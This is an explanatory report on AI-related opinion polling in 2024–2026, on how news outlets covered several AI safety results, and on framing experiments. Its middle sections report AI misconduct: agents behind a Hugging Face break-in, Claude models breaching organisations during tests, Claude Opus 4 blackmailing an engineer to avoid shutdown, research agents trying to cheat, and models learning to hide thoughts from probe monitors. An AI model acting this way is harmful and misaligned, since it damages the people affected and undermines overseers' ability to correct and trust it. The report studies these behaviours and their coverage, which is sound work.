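A national figure can also stay flat because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Rutgers University found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, ending at 46%. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI did rise, from 19% to 30%.

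The Rutgers and YouGov samples are both opt-in. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excludes such polls from his comparison. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel. Opt-in recruitment distorts trends somewhat less than levels, because the bias cancels out when one poll is subtracted from another, as long as the same kind of people keep signing up.

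### The events of 2026 and the dates of the interviews

On the reassuring side, Yoshua Bengio's technical fix was in the news in January 2026, and reports of other safety advances followed in May, August and November. In early September OpenAI presented Astra as its most aligned model yet. The main alarming events came within two months of each other:

- **16–20 July:** Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it recounts in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).
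- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests, which Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).
- **9 September:** Hubinger posted his estimate of the risk of extinction, after Coxon's resignation.
- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).

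Pollsters often publish months after they interview people, so changes in opinion that came before these events can be wrongly credited to them. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported Gallup's results on 29 July, but the interviews took place between 4 and 11 May. Pew published in August and interviewed in June. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, which had collected its answers in the spring. AI made the top ten for the first time, with people ranking AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Roser's comparison appeared in mid-November, but four of its five surveys had finished their latest interviews before OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents.

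The same problem affects the two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which both measured opinion before the alarm over the July incidents. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the interview dates as 17 February to 20 March and 16 June to 19 July. The second round therefore closed the day before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits, and 11 days before Anthropic's disclosure.

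Quinnipiac is more useful because it repeated its harm question in September. By then the public had heard about the rogue agents, the resignation and the calls for a slowdown, and 53% expected more harm than good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. The eleven-point rise therefore came before the alarming summer, which does not seem to have raised the figure further. However, the question is about people's day-to-day lives. A person could find the Hugging Face story frightening without changing their view of how AI affects things like homework and customer service.

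Concern did not clearly fall after good safety news in 2026. The nearest case is in the Annenberg surveys conducted before and after the May report. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, the estimated fall was 1.4 points, and its interval also includes zero. The surveys could detect a large shift, since opposition to new local data centres rose from 48.9% to 60.6% in the same four months.

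Over the other intervals, worry mostly rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety news had reassured people. Quinnipiac found an eleven-point rise over a period that included the January announcement. None of these polls can measure the reaction to the November report, because it came out after the last of them.

### Testing the rise from 36% to 39%

The Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest to measuring the response to the September news. The Straits Times reports that 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society in the four days ending 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. The three-point rise came in a month that included a resignation, a doomsday estimate and a call to slow down, and it looks like an effect of that news.

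The September sample had 1,277 people. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults between 21 and 24 August for what is probably the poll with the 36%. The standard error measures how far the gap between two polls would typically stray from the truth through the luck of who got picked:

> Standard error = √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.0194, or 1.94 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of 3.8 points, which is larger than the observed rise of 3 points. The true change could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 6.8. If opinion had not moved at all, a gap of 3 points or more would still turn up about one time in eight. Weighting the answers makes the real margin a little wider. Rounding may have made the rise look smaller or larger than it was, and if the unrounded figures were nearly four points apart, the rise would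 just about exceed the 3.8-point margin.

Opinion may still have moved, but the polls were too small to settle whether it did. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 36% to 39%, Reuters and Ipsos would have needed about 4,100 people in each poll. Calling a result the "highest since March" adds little evidence of a rise, because one poll in any series has to be the highest.

### How a national average dilutes the effect of a story

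Reassuring news is harder still to detect, because most people never see it. Suppose an article about an alignment breakthrough raises confidence that AI is under control by five points among its readers, and 10% of the public reads it. If the other 90% don't change their minds, then:

> National change = share who read it × change among readers = 0.10 × 5 points = 0.5 points

If two ordinary polls each survey 1,250 people on a question that splits the public evenly, the difference between their results has a margin of error of about 3.9 points. The half-point effect is about an eighth of that. A pollster would need to survey about 157,000 people before the article and another 157,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 1,250 people in each poll, the article would have to shift its readers by about 40 points for the national change to reach the margin of error.

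Half a percentage point is still about 1.3 million American adults, so a news story could give a million people false confidence without visibly changing any of the polls above. The fact that these polls didn't move after good safety news is therefore very weak evidence that such news has no effect.

Alarming news has sometimes reached far more people. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People probably overstate how closely they follow the news, but if the 69% is accurate and the story made those people five points more negative, the national figure would rise by about 3.5 points. That is close to the rise that Reuters and Ipsos found, and still inside the margin of error. So even the year's most widely followed safety story could have had a meaningful effect on its audience that two standard polls could not confirm.

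This difference in reach also makes it unfair to compare reactions to good and bad news. If worry rises after an incident that most people heard about but doesn't fall after a breakthrough that few heard about, people may still respond equally to both kinds of news when they hear it.

### Why timing can't establish the cause

Larger samples would show whether opinion changed, but not why. The most obvious rival explanation is fear of job losses. Quinnipiac's harm figure rose by 11 points, and over the same period the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14, from 56% to 70%. In June 2026, CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reported that 53% of adults feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. This followed a wave of AI-related job cuts, including 17% of the staff at the software firm Intuit.

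Worries about jobs don't fully explain the shift in opinion, though. As YouGov's extinction figure climbed in the first half of 2025, the share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35%, the same as in March 2024. The share expecting fewer jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

Data centres are another possible cause. Local opposition to them rose 11.8 points between the Annenberg surveys, the only significant change in opinion, and people's objections have little to do with alignment. Birnbaum, in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, says that Quinnipiac's respondents mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. Birnbaum also describes AI billionaires spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections, and reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela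 and Iran. Any of these could turn people against AI without their considering whether researchers can control it.

Politics may be the strongest rival explanation to safety news, at least for fear of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest reading, from around September 2026. Both groups lived through the same incidents and announcements, so an explanation based on safety news alone would have to account for why only liberals moved, perhaps because the two groups use different news sources or trust different people. The change of president is a simpler explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in February 2026, with Democrats more doubtful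 than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

Reassuring news poses its own problem because companies choose when to publish it. A laboratory whose models have just misbehaved has a good reason to announce its response, so safety claims will tend to appear when worry is already rising. Someone comparing the dates of announcements with changes in opinion could conclude that reassurance backfires, even if everyone who read the announcements felt calmer.

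### What daily tracking could add

A better study would interview some people every day and record which stories each person had seen. Daily interviews would help separate the effects of events that fall in the same week and would show how long an effect lasts. A monthly poll will usually miss a rise in confidence that fades within a few days.

The record of exposure matters even more, because it avoids the dilution. Asking people what they have read is cheap, but people forget, and those who already feel reassured may be more likely to remember reassuring headlines. Logging the news pages that volunteers open would give a better record, though it would miss what they heard on television or from a friend.

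An ordinary poll with an exposure question added would still be too small. Among 1,250 people, only 125 would have read the breakthrough article, and the margin of error on the difference between them and everyone else would be about nine points. Interviewing the same people before and after the article works much better. In the Annenberg surveys, people's answers about AI's expected impact had a correlation of 0.64 across the two rounds. If answers about control were equally stable, a panel of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom read the article, would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points on the difference between the change in readers and the change in non-readers, before any allowance for weighting. A five-point effect would be clearly detectable.

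At 500 interviews a day, each round would take 20 days, which is expensive but not unreasonable. It still wouldn't be an experiment, because people who open an article about AI safety differ from people who scroll past it. They may also be about to change their minds for other reasons, such as a podcast they heard that morning. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes the differences that were there all along, but it can't remove the effects of these other influences.

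## How news reports present technical safety advances

The effect of a reassuring story is hard to detect in polls, so it helps to examine the content of such stories. Researchers have analysed AI news for years, but mostly to see which harms it covers. There are instructive examples of how the news covers safety advances, but hardly any statistics.

### What researchers have counted

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the negative effects of AI that each article mentioned, and found that 16,312 articles from 27 countries mentioned at least one. Of those articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and deception in elections, and 32.9% mentioned risks to legal rights,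 such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks, which in this study include extinction, misaligned AI and loss of control, appeared in 7.24%.

Even that small figure overstates the subject's prominence, because it leaves out articles that mentioned no harm. Existential risks appeared in only about 2.8% of the 42,853 articles that the researchers could download. Both numbers are approximate because they rely on GPT-4o's labels, about 15% of which were plainly wrong when the researchers compared them with their own on 1,060 harms.

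In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a study of six countries, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos) sorted harms differently. Of the American articles that named a harm, 20% fell into a category for the safety failures and limitations of AI systems. Within this broad category, left-leaning American outlets covered problems such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Their readers would therefore bring different worries to news of a safety advance, and stronger guardrails on a chatbot would do little to reassure someone who fears extinction.

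Partisan differences in AI coverage predate ChatGPT. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's 2018 study of the British media, which Allaham and colleagues quote, found that right-leaning outlets highlighted economics and geopolitics, including automation and national security, while left-leaning ones highlighted discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy.

The two newer studies were not designed to measure how many articles follow a company's announcement or whom journalists quote. For the six-country study, the team filtered out websites that distribute press releases, which removes the announcements themselves but not the articles reporters write from them.

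Allaham and colleagues value news as evidence because journalists are independent of the companies and can uncover harms that the companies would rather not discuss. That is a good reason to rely on news about harms. One story in their sample is about Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because a facial recognition tool had flagged her as a carjacking suspect. A reporter can interview her and check the police record. A reporter can check less when a company announces that its model has stopped misbehaving in tests, because the company usually owns the model, the tests and the training data. The reporter can read the announcement closely and call an outside expert, but the expert probably hasn't seen the data either.

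Neither study counted reports of safety advances, and no other count of them is well known. The 27-country data might make one possible. The researchers used GPT-4o to find 32,439 articles that mentioned an effect of AI, good or bad, and kept the definition broad so that others could study the positive effects. About half of the articles mentioned no negative effect. Identifying the reports of safety advances would still take work, because an article about a remedy nearly always mentions the danger too, and so would be counted as risk coverage in a tally of harms.

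The five cases below are prominent safety claims from 2024 to 2026 that show how a result can become exaggerated by the time it reaches the public. They aren't evidence of how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample and a claim that everybody reported accurately would have attracted less attention.

### Looking inside Claude in 2024

In May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers announced that they had found millions of "features" inside Claude Sonnet, then the company's second most powerful model. A feature is a collection of artificial neurons that corresponds to a concept. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* describes a feature that corresponds to unsafe code. Claude wrote code with a security hole when the researchers stimulated this feature and harmless code when they suppressed it.

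The team could find some concepts inside a large model and change its output by strengthening or weakening them, which was new for a model of this size. This is still far from finding every dangerous concept or certifying that a model is safe.

TIME told readers that nobody understands what goes on inside AI systems, and that Anthropic had made "a breakthrough toward solving this problem". Readers could easily skip the word "toward", though TIME described the research as early-stage further down in the article. Chris Olah, who led the research, told TIME that knowing whether models are safe or only appear safe "would require a lot of progress".

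A bibliography on gwern.net, *‘AI safety’ tag*, lists a 2024 article by Levy on the same research under the headline "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside". The line beneath it makes the weaker claim that the researchers "Have Caught a Glimpse". Both are defensible, but someone scrolling on a phone may see only the headline.

Later results from the method were disappointing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that many features that had seemed clear turned out to be vague when people looked more closely. A feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams mapped the same AI and got different results. For practical work such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better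 than simpler methods.

This is one blog's summary of a large field, and it adds that interpretability is starting to feel exciting again. TIME's 2024 article wasn't wrong when it appeared, but when a method disappoints gradually, over a year or more, editors have no obvious day to report it. Readers who remember the article may still think Anthropic can scan an AI for bad intentions.

### Bengio's fix

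On 15 January 2026, Fortune published an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, reports that Bengio had felt "desperate" about AI three years earlier but had since become more optimistic "by a big margin". The full headline describes the fix as being for "AI's biggest risks".

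The article reports no new experiment. It was prompted by LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, appointing a board and an advisory council. The fix it describes is a design that Bengio calls Scientist AI. Companies now train their models to achieve objectives, such as completing a task or pleasing the user, and Bengio argues that this is how models come to mislead people or resist shutdown. A Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would only make honest predictions about how the world works, and developers could build more capable systems on top of it or use it to supervise AI agents.

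Bengio told Fortune he is "very confident that it is possible to build" AI without hidden goals, and that he increasingly thinks it can be done "in a reasonable number of years". He was expressing confidence in his plan, but the headline described a solution he had already found.

Goldman's article does contain the corrections. According to the seventh of its twenty paragraphs, Bengio's change of mind came from a line of thinking and "not a single breakthrough". The fifteenth adds that he doesn't think a technical solution is enough on its own, since somebody could misuse even a safe method for political ends. Near the end, he admits that few people who work on catastrophic AI risk share his view. Goldman quotes only Bengio, so the people who don't share it don't get to explain why.

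Goldman also mentions that a Scientist AI might use reasoning "grounded in formal logic". An AI can reason logically without anyone having proved that it is safe, but some readers could take the phrase as a promise of mathematical proof. Such a proof would need a precise specification of safe behaviour, which Goldman's article doesn't mention.

### How Claude stopped blackmailing people

The best-documented case began with an alarming Fortune story, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), which reported that Claude Opus 4 often turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had invented the engineer and his affair for a test. The first sentence of the summary beneath the headline makes this clear, but the headline doesn't.

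In one version of the test, the model has the goal of serving American interests and can read and send email. It learns from the messages that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown, object to it or threaten him. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic stressed that such scenarios were highly constructed and didn't reflect typical use.

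This safety research caused fear before it provided any reassurance, and it gave Anthropic a blackmail rate to improve on. In May 2026 the company's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved "a perfect score" on the test, meaning that the models never used blackmail. Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time.

#### What the researchers did

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the technical version, and it is longer and more candid. The researchers worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three invented situations: a chance to blackmail someone, a chance to sabotage research and a chance to frame someone for a crime.

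Kutasov and colleagues began by training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a temptation like those in the test and doesn't give in. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user has an ethical problem and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked just as well even though it looked nothing like the test. They think this is better evidence of a real change, because the model couldn't have learned the answers by practising on similar questions.

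The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's principles, along with stories in which an AI behaves well. That reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They are not sure which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

According to the technical report, Haiku 4.5, the first model in the unbroken run of perfect scores, is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on situations resembling the test. The other, Sonnet 4.5, scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The company's post gives the Sonnet result but doesn't mention that Haiku 4.5 had the same training. The perfect scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are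 better evidence than Haiku 4.5's, since those models were not trained on similar situations.

#### What reached readers

Gupta, writing for the Indian newspaper Mint, told readers that Anthropic had explained what went wrong "and how it has fixed the problem". His story is mostly faithful to the announcement, and the changes in it are small:

- Opus 4's "up to 96%" became "around 96%", so the worst result now reads like a typical one.
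- The 3% appears as a blackmail rate a few paragraphs after the 96%, as if the training had taken the model from one to the other. It was an average over three kinds of misbehaviour, in a different model that had started at 22%.
- A perfect score on a test became behaviour that Anthropic has "eliminated in current models".

This reporting does not seem careless about the larger point. Gupta's last paragraph passes on Anthropic's warning that fully aligning highly intelligent AI is still an unsolved problem and that the company's audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour. The words "eliminated" and "unsolved" appear in the same sentence.

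The Next Web (2026) also reported that Anthropic had eliminated the behaviour from its production models, but specified that the scores of zero came from one evaluation. Its sceptical article pointed out that a blackmail letter harms the victim just as much whether the AI wants to survive or is only imitating a character who does.

Other outlets wrote more sober headlines that focused on the cause of the blackmail. Heise wrote that Anthropic "finds answer". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) attributes the explanation to the company and does not claim that the problem is fixed. Even so, the headline simplifies the cause by including only the more memorable half, the science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats and very little showed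 the AI using tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from the internet, including science fiction.

### What a perfect score can prove

Simple probability gives a limit to what "never" means here. Suppose that a model resorts to blackmail with probability p whenever it meets a situation like the one in the test, and that each test run is independent of the others. The chance of getting n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

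> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of runs, so the run counts here are illustrations. After 100 runs without blackmail, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%, and after 10,000, 0.03%. If AI agents met such situations 100,000 times a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 blackmail attempts a year. These percentages are the highest rates the tests could plausibly have missed, and the true rate could be zero.

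By this standard, Anthropic's claim of improvement is very strong, because even 100 clean runs would leave a large gap between 3% and 96%. Testing can show that the behavior happens much less often, but it can't show that it never happens.

The formula also depends on assumptions that are hard to meet. If 1,000 runs consist of ten invented situations, each repeated 100 times, they show reliably how the model acts in those ten, but they provide, in effect, only ten observations for predicting how it would act in an eleventh. If the ten were a random sample of all such situations, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 26% on the share of situations that would lead to blackmail, which is much higher than 0.3%.

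The blackmail test is also now famous, so newer models may well have been trained on accounts of it. A model that recognises the story about Kyle may behave well only because it has learned what the testers are looking for. The models Kutasov and colleagues tested couldn't have learned about the test this way, because their basic training predated its publication.

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. A model that never blackmails anybody may still do something else that its developers never thought to test for. The technical report describes the 0% as performance on the "current eval suite" and not a guarantee of safety in all possible situations. The company's shorter post makes the same point in more general terms.

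The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 illustrate the problem. According to Anadolu Agency, the Claude models involved included Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Both belong to the generations with perfect scores on the blackmail test. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. The blackmail result was still true, but someone who had read in May that Anthropic had fixed its misbehaving AI would have had good reason to be surprised by the break-ins.

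### Automated researchers and the word "reliably"

The strongest word in a news report sometimes comes from the researchers themselves. In late August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic's programme for visiting fellows, described a system in which AI agents do alignment research. Four months earlier, the company had published a related project under the much more modest title *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), with a subtitle about scaling oversight and no claim of success.

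In the August study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 took on ten kinds of failure one at a time, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on another AI model for about half an hour and looked at the score, then started again. The researchers measured success as the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method covered:

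> Gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that gives honest answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards has closed three quarters of the gap, or 30 of the missing 40 points. Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They improved every one, which is a fair reason to write "reliably", but readers may not expect the word to cover a case in which 74% of the gap remains.

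The study's best methods also worked on tests that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on. Those practice models were small, most of them with two to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but the researchers also saw improvements when they ran the process directly on two bigger models, the larger with 72 billion. Other researchers had already described and built tests for every failure in the main study. At the end of the report's summary, the researchers suggest that automated research "on well-characterized failures may be practical in the near term". This is much more modest than the report's title, since the failures that worry people like Hubinger are the ones nobody yet knows how to measure.

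In its public announcement, Anthropic is blunter about success ("Claude's methods worked") but also discusses the limits at length. It says that the failures were narrow, that some failures have no benchmark, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. It also discloses that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

The comparison with human researchers is the part most likely to mislead. According to the announcement, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human experts closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of the human proposals, and the 85% is the best of about 150 attempts by the agents. Chen and colleagues add that picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the agents' result. When Anthropic compares Claude's best method with the best human proposal, Claude's is only 20% better. The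 agents, unlike the humans, could also revise their methods after seeing the scores. Both the report and the announcement warn readers not to treat this as a direct contest, but someone who looks only at the chart will still see 85% against 20%.

TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented an Anthropic safety study as an early look at AI systems that train other AI systems. This framing matched Anthropic's own announcement, which begins "As AI begins to build itself". TechCrunch's opening paragraph was more precise than the paper's title, because it described reliable improvement "on a set of alignment benchmarks". A reader might reasonably have finished the article more worried than before, since self-improving AI is what some specialists fear most.

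### Goodfire's probes

Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* covers a method that the interpretability company Goodfire unveiled on 5 November 2026. Goodfire had given TIME exclusive access to the paper before publication.

Developers usually reward a model for getting the right answer, however it got there, so models learn to cheat. Goodfire uses a probe, a very small AI model that recognises the pattern of activity inside a larger model when it is "thinking" about a certain concept. During training, Goodfire penalises the larger model whenever the probe detects the concept of cheating. In one experiment, the company gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, which it told them not to open. Models trained normally learned to open the file almost every time, while those trained with the probe almost never did. The researchers then gave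 both kinds of model chess problems. The normally trained model cheated 99% of the time and the probe-trained model less than 1%, although nobody had penalised it for cheating at chess.

It is impressive that the habit carried over from maths to chess, but it is unclear whether it would carry over to the systems people worry about, because Goodfire has tried the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote the paper, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method work better. That is a hypothesis, and the 2024 work on features is a reason for caution, because methods that worked on artificially simple AIs failed on real language models.

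Some researchers also consider this sort of training taboo. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects a certain thought, the model may learn to represent the thought in a form the probe can't detect, and developers would lose their warning. Fel responds that recalibrating the probe could make the thought detectable again, and that more sophisticated tools might find it when recalibration fails. Kutasov and colleagues have a similar worry that training a model on questions resembling the test could make the test a less reliable check on whether the fix worked.

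Booth's article covers nearly all of this. It gives the size of the models in its fourth paragraph and includes the objection. It also quotes an outside expert, Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who thinks the method "could be a breakthrough" if the benefits justify the human effort. Booth discloses that Goodfire's investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns TIME. As a caution, he adds that people hailed training on human ratings as a safety breakthrough in 2022, and that it made chatbots more polite but also trained them to flatter users.

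The headline says that "scientists" have found a way to control AI, but not that they work for Goodfire, a company that rents out interpretability tools. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, was more careful, telling TIME that the method could be among the biggest advances in alignment "if we manage to scale this technology" and overcome the problem of hidden thoughts.

### Which caveats survive

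| Announcement | What the researchers had | Strongest public wording | A limit that readers could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside Claude, May 2024 | Control over some concepts in one model | "Breakthrough toward solving this problem", in a news article | The research is in its early stages (further down) |
| Scientist AI, January 2026 | A design and a research plan | "Found a fix", in a headline | Technology alone is not enough (15th paragraph of 20) |
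| Blackmail, May 2026 | No blackmail in the company's tests | "Eliminated in current models", in a news article | Alignment remains unsolved (last paragraph) |
| Automated researchers, August 2026 | Better scores on tests of ten known failures | "Reliably", in the researchers' own title | The gains are on benchmarks (first paragraph) |
| Goodfire's probes, November 2026 | Much less cheating by small models | "A New Way to Control AI's Behavior", in a headline | The models were 1/300 of full size (fourth paragraph) |

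In every case the coverage mentioned at least one serious limit, so it would be unfair to accuse these journalists of hiding the uncertainty. Most of the exaggeration is in the headlines. People who read Goldman or Booth to the end will have a fairly accurate picture, but those who see only the headlines could believe that scientists found a fix in January and a means of control in November.

The limits that news reports keep also tend to be general. "Alignment is still unsolved" is easy to repeat because it is short and needs no explanation. Gupta's readers learned that, but they did not learn that Haiku 4.5 had been trained on similar situations, or that the 3% was an average over three tests. Readers would need those details to judge how much the result matters. The general warning is compatible with almost any level of progress, so a reader can accept it and still overrate the particular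 advance. Booth's 1/300 is an exception, perhaps because it is specific and short.

Who gets quoted also matters. Gupta quotes only Anthropic, and Goldman quotes only Bengio. Booth quotes three people from Goodfire and one outsider, Saphra. She supplied the word "breakthrough", so outside experts don't always make coverage more cautious, but she also raised a practical question about cost that Goodfire had less reason to bring up.

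Some readers see only part of an article. EIN Presswire's *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* appears to be a copy of a 2024 TIME story whose headline continues "A New Discovery Could Change That". The copy stops after the paragraph reporting that researchers had scanned the "brain" of a frontier model, so it omits the remark about early stages, which comes several paragraphs later in the original.

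## Experiments on how news framing changes views of AI risk

Researchers have tested how people respond to alarming stories about AI and to stories about its benefits, but apparently not to stories about an advance in alignment. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Only about 31 of them (12.4%) used survey experiments, and hardly any of the empirical work dealt with artificial general intelligence, the focus of most discussion about losing control of AI. The existing experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of how readers respond to safety claims.

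### Alarming headlines

The largest set of experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI causes now, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, an online panel that pays people to answer surveys. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second study.

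Each participant in the three main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the three main groups.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. They found no consistent sign that the headlines made people care less about immediate harms.

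The capability question combined what AI will do with what it could do, asking how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but never will has no good answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their article reports effects on existential risk only for capability. Their headlines may have made catastrophe seem more possible without making people expect it.

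The group that read only good news is the most relevant to whether good news reassures people. The article charts this group's ratings but doesn't give a figure for how much the good news lowered or raised worry about existential risk, because the experiment was designed to test a different hypothesis. Anyone could calculate that figure from the data, which are in a public archive. Judging by the precision of the other results, the margin of error would be around 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Even a clear result would concern headlines about AI's useful abilities, which might make a worried reader think that AI is becoming more powerful.

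### Good news about AI

Longer texts have had larger effects. A survey experiment in May 2024 compared two mock news articles of just over 400 words with a one-sentence definition of AI. The positive article said AI would bring better diagnoses, safer streets and personalised lessons. The negative one covered the same areas and warned, for example, that students might never learn to write. About 830 people read the positive article, 880 the negative one and 1,330 only the definition.

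On a seven-point scale of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the positive article moved people 0.24 points towards the benefits, and the negative article moved them 0.67 points towards the risks. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The positive article didn't lower support, although the researchers had predicted it would.

All these numbers may be skewed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a filter they couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article. The remaining readers were probably more patient than the control group, and patient people may have different opinions about AI. Each article also combined several topics, so the results don't show which of them changed people's minds.

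The articles may have changed views more than the single sentences in an earlier experiment because they were longer. In 2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a sentence about social progress with one about a "Pandora's box". Support for developing AI was 59% among people who saw the first, 55% among those who saw the second, and 58% among those who saw neither. Pictures, including some of menacing robots from films, made no difference.

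Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 people in Germany read a news-style article about AI in science communication. Those who read a version emphasising progress trusted AI more than those who read a version emphasising risk. The experiment compared two opposing versions, so the progress version may have reassured people or the risk version may have worried them.

#### Good news about one problem

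News that researchers have fixed one AI failure might also make people less worried about other AI risks. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, came close to testing this with environmental news. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI saves energy, to read that it consumes enormous amounts, or to read nothing. Half of the messages came from a scientist and half from a journalist. People then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

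The good news raised ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the bad news lowered them by 29.4. The good news raised ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by only 1.8 points, which is well within what chance would produce, while the bad news lowered them by 10.5.

If safety news works in the same way, people who read that Claude no longer blackmails anyone would become more confident about blackmail but not much else. Brodeur and colleagues caution that their positive message was mostly about energy-saving buildings, while the negative one was about AI technologies more generally. The negative message may have affected more attitudes simply because it was broader. The positive message also had an effect outside its main topic, raising people's willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points.

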